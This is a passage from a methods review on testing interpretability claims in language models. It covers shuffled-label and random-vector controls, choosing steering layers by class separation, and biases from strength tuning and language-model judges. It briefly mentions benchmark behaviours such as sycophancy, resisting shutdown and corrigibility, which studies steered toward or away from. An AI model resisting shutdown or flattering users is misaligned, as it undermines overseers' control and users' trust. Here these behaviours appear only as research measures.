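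Some nulls don't test anything when the researcher refits the direction. For example, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists randomly rotating a layer's activations as an option that takes little compute. Rotation would leave every d in the flattery study unchanged, because the difference in means rotates along with the activations. Rotation is useful for testing claims about individual activation dimensions, because it mixes those dimensions together.

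### Random vectors in steering

Steering needs its own comparisons because adding any sufficiently large vector can change what a model does. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested how much of a steering effect depends on the particular vector. They computed a difference-in-means vector from 128 contrast pairs and added it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B to try to stop the model from agreeing with users who are wrong. They mainly measured how far this shifted the model's preference between two fixed answers.

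They compared it with 960 other vectors. They adjusted each vector's strength until all of them had about the same side effects, measured by how much each changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. Vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees, so matching length alone might have compared a strong intervention with a weak one.

There were three kinds of control vector, with 320 of each: random directions, random mixtures of the top eight principal components of the activations, and vectors built from the original contrast pairs after swapping each pair's labels with 50% probability. The real vector had a mean effect of 4.23.

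| Control vectors | 95th percentile of effects | Number that beat the real vector | Holm-corrected p | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0% |
| Random mixtures of main components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 7.8% |
| Swapped labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 25.3% |

Luo and colleagues had set a p-value threshold of 0.01 in advance. The vector met it against the first two kinds of control but narrowly missed it against the third. If two of the swapped-label vectors had outperformed it instead of four, the p-value would have been 0.0094 and the vector would have passed.

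The last column helps to explain the result. Even with labels swapped at random, a quarter of the vectors still pointed largely the same way as the real one. Suppose that the difference between the two texts in each pair has length 5, with 3 units along a direction that all the pairs share and 4 units that are peculiar to the pair. With n pairs and random signs, the shared parts mostly cancel, leaving about 3/√n. The other parts shrink at the same rate, to about 4/√n, so the whole average has a length of about 5/√n. The typical cosine with the shared direction is therefore 3/5, or 0.6, however many pairs there are. The researchers then scale the short average back up to match the side effects, which also enlarges whatever part of it lies along the real direction. In Qwen3-14B, the corresponding ratio was 0.606, and the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.577.

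The p-value remains valid despite this overlap. As in any permutation test, it requires only that the real labelling would be as likely as any other to produce the best vector if the labels meant nothing. When the labels do mean something, the overlap makes the controls stronger and a real effect harder to detect. All four vectors that beat the real one had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were nearly copies of it. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence that the vector isn't specific to the concept.

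The requirement about the labels is open to question because, in every training pair, the positive answer began with "No" and the negative one with "Yes". A vector that only favoured "No" could pass the test without having anything to do with flattery or truth.

Luo and colleagues first tried 100 controls of each kind. The smallest possible p-value was 1/101, which Holm's correction for three comparisons raised to 3/101, or about 0.03, so no vector could have met the threshold of 0.01, however well it worked. With 320 controls, the smallest possible corrected value is 3/321, or about 0.0093. The more common threshold of 0.05 would require only about 60 controls of each kind.

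Plotting effect against cosine similarity to the real vector gives a fuller picture than the three tests. Random vectors produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average, so a comparison with no steering would have credited the real vector with an effect that almost any vector produces. Vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 produced 73% of the effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.7 produced 91%. Reversing the real vector moved the preference by −3.90. Direction clearly matters, but many rather different vectors work nearly as well, so the experiment can't identify this one as "the" direction for the behaviour. These figures describe one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues made this analysis after seeing the results.

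Raj reports a result that seems to conflict with this one. Across the 109 frozen settings, vectors from shuffled labels had an average effect near zero, far below that of the real vectors. But shuffled vectors point away from the real one about as often as towards it, so their effects can cancel in an average even if some are large. Raj drew only 20 vectors per comparison, too few to show how often a shuffled vector's effect comes close to the real vector's.

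For each of 64 facts, Luo and colleagues also compared how models responded to a user who had the fact wrong and to a user who had it right. They tested two models with two scoring methods. In all four combinations, steering raised the score for correcting mistaken users. In three of them, it also lowered the score when the user was right, by more than the limit the researchers had set. A vector that makes a model contradict everyone would produce this pattern, and testing only mistaken users would have made the steering look successful.

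### A scrambled direction as a stricter test

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) compared covariance-matched directions with scrambled-label ones in the same experiment. The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then asked the models to explain their answers, to find out whether the computation behind the explanation still used the information about the expert's choice.

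In Llama-3.2-3B, a direction for the expert's choice explained about 95% of the variation in held-out data. Erasing it from the model's activations shifted the next-word prediction at the start of the explanation 0.28% as much as changing the expert's choice in the prompt did. This effect is small, but it was statistically significant and reliably larger than the effect of erasing a random direction drawn with the activations' covariance.

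The other control was a direction fitted by the same procedure, but with the answer options scrambled. Erasing this direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh had decided beforehand that the share must be reliably below 50%, so the result failed the test. Most of the effect apparently came from how the procedure builds directions, and a researcher who had used only the covariance-matched control would have missed this.

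Luo and colleagues' finding suggests another possible reason for the failure. If the scrambled directions also kept much of the real direction, some of that 61% to 76% could be the real effect. Reporting the cosine between each scrambled direction and the real one would help distinguish these explanations. Eftekharizadeh appropriately concludes only that the failed control leaves the claim "not established".

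The study also measured how much each erasure changed the activations. Erasing a direction removes only what the activation contains along it, so erasing two directions of equal length can change the activation by very different amounts. In the scrambled comparison, the typical change was 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the real one, so size doesn't explain the failure. Size may explain the study's only pass, which was in Llama-3.2-1B. There, replacing the information about the expert's choice had a larger effect than either control, but the real edits were about three times as large as the scrambled ones and about twelve times as large as the covariance-matched ones.

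### Choosing a comparison for each claim

To claim that flattery can be read from the activations, the flattery researcher should first compare her result with those from shuffled labels, repeating her whole procedure for each shuffle. This accounts for overfitting and selection. She should then shuffle labels only among texts of similar length, to control for length, her main confound. If she wants to claim that the model learned to represent flattery, she also needs a comparison with networks that have random weights. If she wants to sell a monitor, she needs a comparison with a text-only classifier.

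The claim that layer 17 is the best layer also needs checking against random networks, because the comparison can change how the layers rank. Suppose d is 1.6 at layer 3 and 1.5 at layer 17, but random networks reach 1.4 at layer 3 and only 0.3 at layer 17. Layer 3 is then slightly better for detection, but training has added much more at layer 17. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a similar difference between layers in a small Pythia model tested for signs of memorised text. Averaged over layers, a random network produced about three fifths of the trained model's effect. But the random network's effect was largest at the first layer and had vanished by the sixth, while the trained model's was largest at the fourth and still clear at the sixth. The average alone would have made the finding look mostly like an artefact of the architecture.

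To test whether a direction changes behaviour, a researcher needs to compare it with other steering vectors, because the nulls for separation involve no steering. She should steer with random vectors at matched side effects to see what steering in an arbitrary direction does. She should also steer with vectors computed from shuffled labels, and report their cosines with the real vector. A third comparison is a vector for a plausible rival explanation, such as longer replies or general cheerfulness. If the cheerfulness vector makes the replies just as flattering, her original vector may be misnamed even though it works.

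## Whether good separation means good steering

The flattery researcher wants to make a model's replies less flattering, so she needs to choose a layer at which to add her vector. Trying all 32 layers at six strengths would take 192 steered runs, and she would have to generate and score replies for each one. She already has a d for every layer, but these values are inflated because she computed them on the same pairs she used to build the directions. A d of 2.0 at layer 17 is therefore poor evidence that the layer separates new texts, let alone that it steers well. She could still use the values to pick the three layers with the highest d to try first, which would take 18 runs, and then measure the final choice on new prompts.

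If she uses d only to choose a layer, she will notice a poor choice because the replies will barely change. But if she reports d as evidence that her vector controls flattery, no later step would reveal the mistake.

### Why an inflated score can still rank layers

To choose a layer, the scores only need to rank the layers correctly. In the simplified model used earlier, the in-sample d is about √(δ² + 2k/n), where δ is the true difference, k is the effective dimension and n is the number of texts per class. If k is the same at every layer, fitting adds the same amount, 2k/n, to every squared d. Suppose 2k/n is 1 and three layers have true differences of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Their in-sample d values are then about 1.12, 1.41 and 1.80, which are all too high but in the right order.

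Random error can still swap the order of two layers with similar scores, but choosing the wrong one makes little difference if the layers are nearly equal. The ranking becomes unreliable when effective dimension varies a lot between layers, as it did between layers 9 and 17 in the earlier example.

Even a perfect ranking of layers by how well they separate the classes would help in choosing a layer to steer only if the layers that separate well also steer well. Researchers have to test whether they do, because it can't be derived from a formula.

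### Comparing behaviours at one layer

Braun and colleagues, and later Braun in the master's thesis, asked why steering works better for some behaviours than for others. Both studies used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets on subjects from religious belief to accepting shutdown. For each dataset, they computed a difference-in-means vector at layer 13 from 250 training pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. They measured how far adding the vector, usually at a strength of 1, shifted the model's preference for the intended answer over the other one. The thesis also varied the strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and summarised steerability as the slope of the average preference against strength.

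Datasets with a higher d′ had larger average effects, ranked higher on the slope, and had fewer answers that shifted the wrong way. All three rank correlations were statistically significant. Braun notes that they don't establish a cause, since a model that represents a behaviour along one clear direction might both separate the examples well and respond well to steering.

These correlations compare different behaviours at the same layer. They support using d′ to predict which of several behaviours will be easy to steer, but they don't show whether d′ is useful for choosing a layer to steer one behaviour.

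The thesis also measured separation along the directions of two trained classifiers. Even for datasets that steered badly, these directions often separated the classes with little overlap. This separation is weak evidence about the model, because Braun trained and scored the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations, which have 4,096 dimensions each. For one classifier, linear discriminant analysis, d′ did not correlate significantly with d′ along the difference in means. Separation along the best classifying direction is therefore a poor substitute for separation along the steering vector itself.

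### Comparing layers for one behaviour

Hundia and colleagues tested d′ as a guide to choosing layers in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They studied sycophancy, hallucination, survival instinct (resisting shutdown), corrigibility (accepting correction) and myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later). They split the questions into training, validation and test sets as described earlier.

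They computed d′ on the training questions at 22 layers. They then steered at either the layer with the highest d′ or the three highest, using five strengths, and made all remaining choices by validation accuracy. To compare this with a full sweep, they calculated the share of the possible improvement that each shortcut recovered on the test questions:

share = (accuracy at chosen layer − unsteered accuracy) / (accuracy at best layer − unsteered accuracy)

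Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ took 5 runs and recovered a median of 83% across the 15 combinations of model and behaviour. Trying the top three layers and keeping the best took 15 runs and recovered a median of 97%. The full sweep took 110 runs.

The results varied widely around those medians. The table gives test accuracy for five of the 15 combinations.

| Model and behaviour | Unsteered | Highest d′ | Best of top three | Full sweep |
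|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, myopic reward | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Qwen, survival instinct | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gemma, hallucination | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Llama, hallucination | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

In five of the 15 combinations, the top layer recovered the whole improvement, and in another five it recovered less than two thirds. For sycophancy on Llama, steering at that layer was worse than not steering, but even the full sweep improved that case by only 0.02, or one question out of 50. The median gap between the top layer and the best one was 0.04, or two questions. Many of the differences between layers are therefore too small to measure with this test set.

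A high d′ did not make the choice of layer more reliable. For hallucination, the highest d′ in each model was between 5.0 and 6.0, and the layer with that d′ recovered 27% to 63% of the improvement. For survival instinct, the highest d′ was only 1.7 to 1.9, but the layer with that d′ recovered 75% to 100%.

The low values for survival instinct also help limit how much overfitting could have contributed to the other values. If the effective dimension is similar for all five behaviours, fitting alone can't produce a d′ above 1.9 at any layer, since survival instinct never exceeded that. With the inflation removed, myopic reward's d′ of 7.6 would then still be at least 7.4. For survival instinct, fitting could account for most of the score. The layer with the highest d′ still steered well for that behaviour, so it is unclear whether d′ explains the success.

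### Would a random layer have done as well?

Hundia and colleagues compare their shortcuts with the full sweep, but not with a random layer or a fixed layer near the middle. In Llama and Qwen, the best layers for multiple-choice questions were all between 11 and 18, except for sycophancy on Llama, where the best was layer 20. Always steering at layer 14 might have given much of the improvement without computing the shortcuts.

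Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, included the comparison with random layers. They steered five models towards six personality traits and beliefs, using about 700 pairs to build each vector and 100 other questions to test it. One of their baselines picks layers by separation alone. The separation score they describe is the variance between the classes divided by the total variance along the vector. For two classes of equal size, this works out as

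separation = d² / (d² + 4)

It always rises with d, so it ranks layers in the same order as d computed on the same activations. The table shows the average probability of the intended answer, in percent, when they steered at one layer.

| Model | Unsteered | Random layer | Layer with highest separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 |
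| Qwen, 3 billion | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 |

Choosing the layer by separation beat choosing one at random in only two of the five models, and in the smallest Qwen model it did worse than no steering. This is much less encouraging than the 83% from Hundia and colleagues, but they tuned the strength at each layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues used a strength of 1 throughout. Vectors have different lengths at different layers, so a fixed strength can steer too weakly at a good layer or too strongly at another. The two results are compatible if d′ finds layers where some strength works well, but not necessarily a strength of 1.

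### From multiple choice to written replies

A multiple-choice answer takes one token, but a written reply can run to hundreds and drift or become incoherent along the way. Hundia and colleagues repeated their experiment with written replies, using 128 training, 32 validation and 32 test pairs for each behaviour. They made the training pairs by giving the model opposite instructions, such as always agreeing with the user and always putting accuracy first. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, scored the steered replies.

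The usefulness of d′ depended on which tokens they used to build the vector.

| Activation used | Median share recovered, highest d′ | Median share recovered, best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the reply | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the reply | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the reply | 33% | 90% |

For activations from just before the reply, the highest d′ was between 15.6 and 29.3, depending on the model. For averages over the reply, it was never above 6.9, yet the layer with the highest d′ was a more reliable choice for steering. This is probably because, just before the reply, the model has processed two openly different instructions but has not yet acted on either. The activations can separate the instructions almost perfectly at layers where adding the vector has little effect. For hallucination on Llama, steering with the vector from just before the reply gave a score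 of 0.44 at the layer with the highest d′, compared with 0.97 at the best layer for steering and 0.28 without steering.

They also tested whether the sign of a steered reply's projection could show if steering had worked on that reply. For multiple-choice questions, the sign almost always matched the outcome for the three behaviours with high d′, but the match was close to chance for survival instinct and sycophancy. For written replies, the results were inconsistent across models and behaviours, so checking projections can't replace reading the replies.

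### When the model has the information but steering goes elsewhere

A concept can also be easy to read at a layer that is bad for steering. Information from an early layer may still be readable in a late one, but a vector added there has few layers left in which to change behaviour. In the written-reply experiments with last-token vectors on Qwen, the layers with the highest d′ for corrigibility, hallucination and sycophancy were between 24 and 30, while the best steering layers were between 14 and 18. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses AUROC for detection but a different measure to choose steering layers.

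Even at a suitable layer, a vector may change something other than the concept it is named after. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) studied Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli first trained probes on Moshi's activations to tell angry, happy and surprised speech apart. On speakers left out of training, the probes were 66% accurate at layer 8 and 68% accurate at layer 24, compared with 33% for guessing.

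Kuli then built a vector for each emotion by subtracting the average activation for neutral speech from the average for that emotion. Moshi read 720 emotionally neutral sentences aloud with these vectors added at layers 0, 8 and 24, and a separate classifier estimated the emotion in each recording.

| Vector added | Probability of intended emotion | Probability of "happy" | Probability of intended emotion in real recordings |
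|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.177 | 0.328 | 0.717 |
| Surprised | 0.136 | 0.463 | 0.458 |
| Happy | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.633 |
| Sad | 0.650 | 0.037 | 0.448 |

The angry and surprised vectors mostly made the model sound happy. Random vectors of the same length barely changed the emotions it expressed, so the emotion vectors clearly had an effect, but often not the intended one.

The way Kuli built the vectors helps to explain this. Angry, happy and surprised speech all differ from neutral speech in some of the same ways. Suppose activations have two dimensions, with averages of (0, 0) for neutral speech, (5, 1) for angry speech and (5, −1) for happy speech, and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The angry vector is (5, 1), and it separates angry from neutral speech with a d of 5.1. But adding it moves an activation 5 units towards what anger and happiness have in common and only 1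 unit towards anger in particular. A probe that distinguishes anger from happiness can use the second dimension alone, but steering with the angry vector changes both.

Kuli found this overlap in the real vectors. At layer 24, two angry vectors built from different speakers had a cosine of 0.65, while an angry and a surprised vector from different speakers had a cosine of 0.60. Removing half of the shared component raised the probability of anger from 0.184 to 0.288 and lowered that of happiness from 0.334 to 0.162. But removing all of it reduced anger to 0.016, and removing even half made the surprised vector worse. The overlap is therefore only part of the explanation, and Kuli also considers limits on the emotions Moshi can produce.

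The d between angry and neutral speech on held-out data would not have shown any of this, however large the test set. To find out whether a vector is specific, a researcher has to measure the behaviours it might be confused with.

### Why steering works on some inputs and not others

Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that a steering vector's effect varies widely between inputs and is the opposite of the intended one for many of them. They found that some behaviours were hardly steerable, and that steerability depended mainly on the dataset.

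Braun's later work suggests a reason. If the differences between paired activations point in many directions, they partly cancel when averaged into a steering vector, which then resembles few of them. Individual differences were typically about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset have the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector is the inverse of this ratio, which is about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least steerable.

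Braun tried seven ways of writing the training examples, including adding instructions and worked examples, but none solved the problem. The resulting vectors were often very different, with cosine similarity averaging as low as 0.07 between some types, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Even in the six most steerable datasets, 9.5% to 22.5% of answers moved the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt. Braun concludes that some behaviours don't have a representation that a single vector can capture.

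Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) disagree in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, arguing that a useful vector often exists but takes a lot of searching to find, because the right layer and strength differ from one concept to another. An experiment that uses the same layer for every concept, as Braun's did with layer 13, can't distinguish a bad vector from a good one at the wrong layer.

Hundia and colleagues' survival-instinct results support this argument. Although d′ never exceeded 1.9, a full sweep found layers that raised accuracy by 0.16 to 0.32. But searching doesn't remove all the differences between concepts. Robertson and colleagues measured how much each concept's direction changes between questions, which they call granularity. Concepts with higher granularity took longer to optimise (r = 0.44) and reached lower scores even after a search (r = −0.46). By the second correlation,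 granularity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the best scores, so both explanations remain possible.

### Other ways to shortlist layers

Robertson and colleagues rank layers by how closely the activation differences align across pairs. At each layer, they take the difference between the two activations in every pair, then average the cosines between these differences. They take these activations from the last token before the reply, but build the steering vector from activations averaged over the reply, which worked better for steering.

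One advantage of this score over an in-sample d is that it is about zero when the activations are pure noise and the pairs are independent, because the differences from two pairs are as likely to point apart as together. An in-sample d would be well above zero. But differences can also point the same way because of repeated wording. Robertson and colleagues combined five pairs of instructions with 100 questions to get 500 differences per concept, so about a fifth of the cosines compare differences from the same pair of instructions.

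Robertson and colleagues tested the ranking in a search over layers and strengths with a budget of 50 trials. Limiting the search to the 15 layers with the most agreement reduced the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score by 39.8% on average across three model families. That target is based on each search's own best score, so a search that finds only mediocre settings could also reach it quickly. Readers therefore need the final scores as well, and Robertson and colleagues report that the shorter search largely preserved them.

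Nguyen and colleagues favour layers where the pair differences are spread out. They treat each difference as a point and score a layer by the total length of the shortest set of lines that connects all the points. For three differences at (3, 0), (3, 1) and (3, 3), the lines have lengths 1 and 2, so the score is 3. Moving all three points to the right by 10 would greatly increase the average difference between the classes but leave the score at 3. Class separation can still affect the score indirectly, because they rescale every activation dimension before computing it. They also prove that as variation between examples grows while the class averages stay fixed, the score rises and separation falls.

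Nguyen and colleagues report that their method did better than LayerNavigator, which Le and Le also used, in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in four. The version of the score described above did better in only seven, tied in one and did worse in seven. A variant that first scales every difference to the same length matches the reported count, but it discards those lengths, which Nguyen and colleagues say other methods overlook. Trying two versions and reporting the better one is also a form of selection.

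The variant is high when the differences point in many directions, while the score of Robertson and colleagues is high when the differences point in similar directions. They can't both be good general guides for the same kind of vector. The experiments differ in models, tasks, token positions and tuning of steering strength, so they don't show which is right. A researcher who relies on either should check it against some steered runs.

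| Criterion | What it measures | Extra cost | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| d on the training pairs | Gap between the classes relative to their spread | Almost none | Overfitting that differs between layers |
| Agreement between pairs | Whether the pairs differ in the same direction | Almost none | Repeated templates or instructions |
| Length of connecting lines | How widely the pair differences scatter | Small, but grows with the square of the number of pairs | Outliers and noise that add length |
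| Steering sweep | Change in behaviour | A steered run for each layer and strength, plus scoring | Lucky validation prompts and errors in scoring |

If the flattering texts are always longer, the difference in length may raise both d and agreement at layers that represent length well. Only the sweep measures what the researcher wants to change, so the other three measures are best used to decide which layers to sweep. She can also add one or two layers near the middle of the model to her shortlist, whatever their scores. This takes 6 to 12 more runs and lets her check whether the layers she chose using d steer better than a default choice.

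### Overfitting the strength

The best setting in a sweep tends to score above its true accuracy on the validation questions used to choose it, an effect called the winner's curse. If a setting has a true accuracy of 0.80, its accuracy on 50 validation questions has a standard error of about 0.057. Among 110 equally good settings with independent errors, the best would score about 0.94 on average. Among 15, it would score about 0.90. In practice, the errors are correlated because every setting answers the same questions, so the bias is smaller. Sweeping only a shortlist reduces the bias and saves time, and scoring the chosen setting on separate test questions removes the bias from the reported result.

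Strength needs particular care because a stronger push often improves the intended measure while making the output worse in other ways. Kuli used separate sentences to choose a strength of 0.30, because above that the speech lost intelligibility faster than the emotion improved. Even at 0.30, another program transcribing the speech had an error rate of 71.5% with the surprised vector, compared with 24.3% without steering. Hundia and colleagues rejected any combination of layer and strength that produced fewer than 29 reasonably fluent replies out of 32. Such limits also need checking on test prompts, because Raj's results showed that settings chosen to stay just within a limit often exceed it on new questions.

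### Overfitting the judge

Researchers often use another language model as a judge to score thousands of steered replies, and the search will favour settings whose replies the judge scores too highly. In an example from Hundia and colleagues, Gemma, steered at a strength of 10, answered a question about accepting a change to its style by repeating "What's gonna make it even better?" The judge scored this 3 for corrigibility, on a scale from −5 to 5. Without the fluency check, a sweep could have chosen that setting.

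The check would not have caught another of their examples, because the reply was fluent. The unsteered model was asked to choose between a small reward now and a larger one in a year, and it replied that it does not want or need rewards. On the paper's scale for myopic reward, an answer with no clear stance should get 0, but the judge gave this one −5, the score for a strong preference for the long term. When steering then produced a reply worth 5, the measured change was 10 points instead of 5.

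New test prompts don't solve this problem if the same judge scores them, because its errors will favour the same settings again. For instance, Kuli's emotion classifier tends to label silence as sad, so a vector that only made the model quieter could have looked like a success. Kuli therefore scored only clips with at least 1.5 seconds of speech. The sad vector's score of 0.650 is still somewhat suspect, since real recordings of sad speech scored only 0.448. The steered speech may be unusually sad, or it may exaggerate whatever the classifier responds to.

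The flattery researcher could have the same trouble if her judge gives high scores to replies with exclamation marks. She would choose the layer and strength that most reduce exclamation marks, and the same judge's test score would seem to confirm her choice. For the final test she should use a different judge and compare her vector with random vectors adjusted to have the same side effects, as Luo and colleagues did. She should also ask someone to rate perhaps 50 steered and 50 unsteered replies in random order, without saying which are which.
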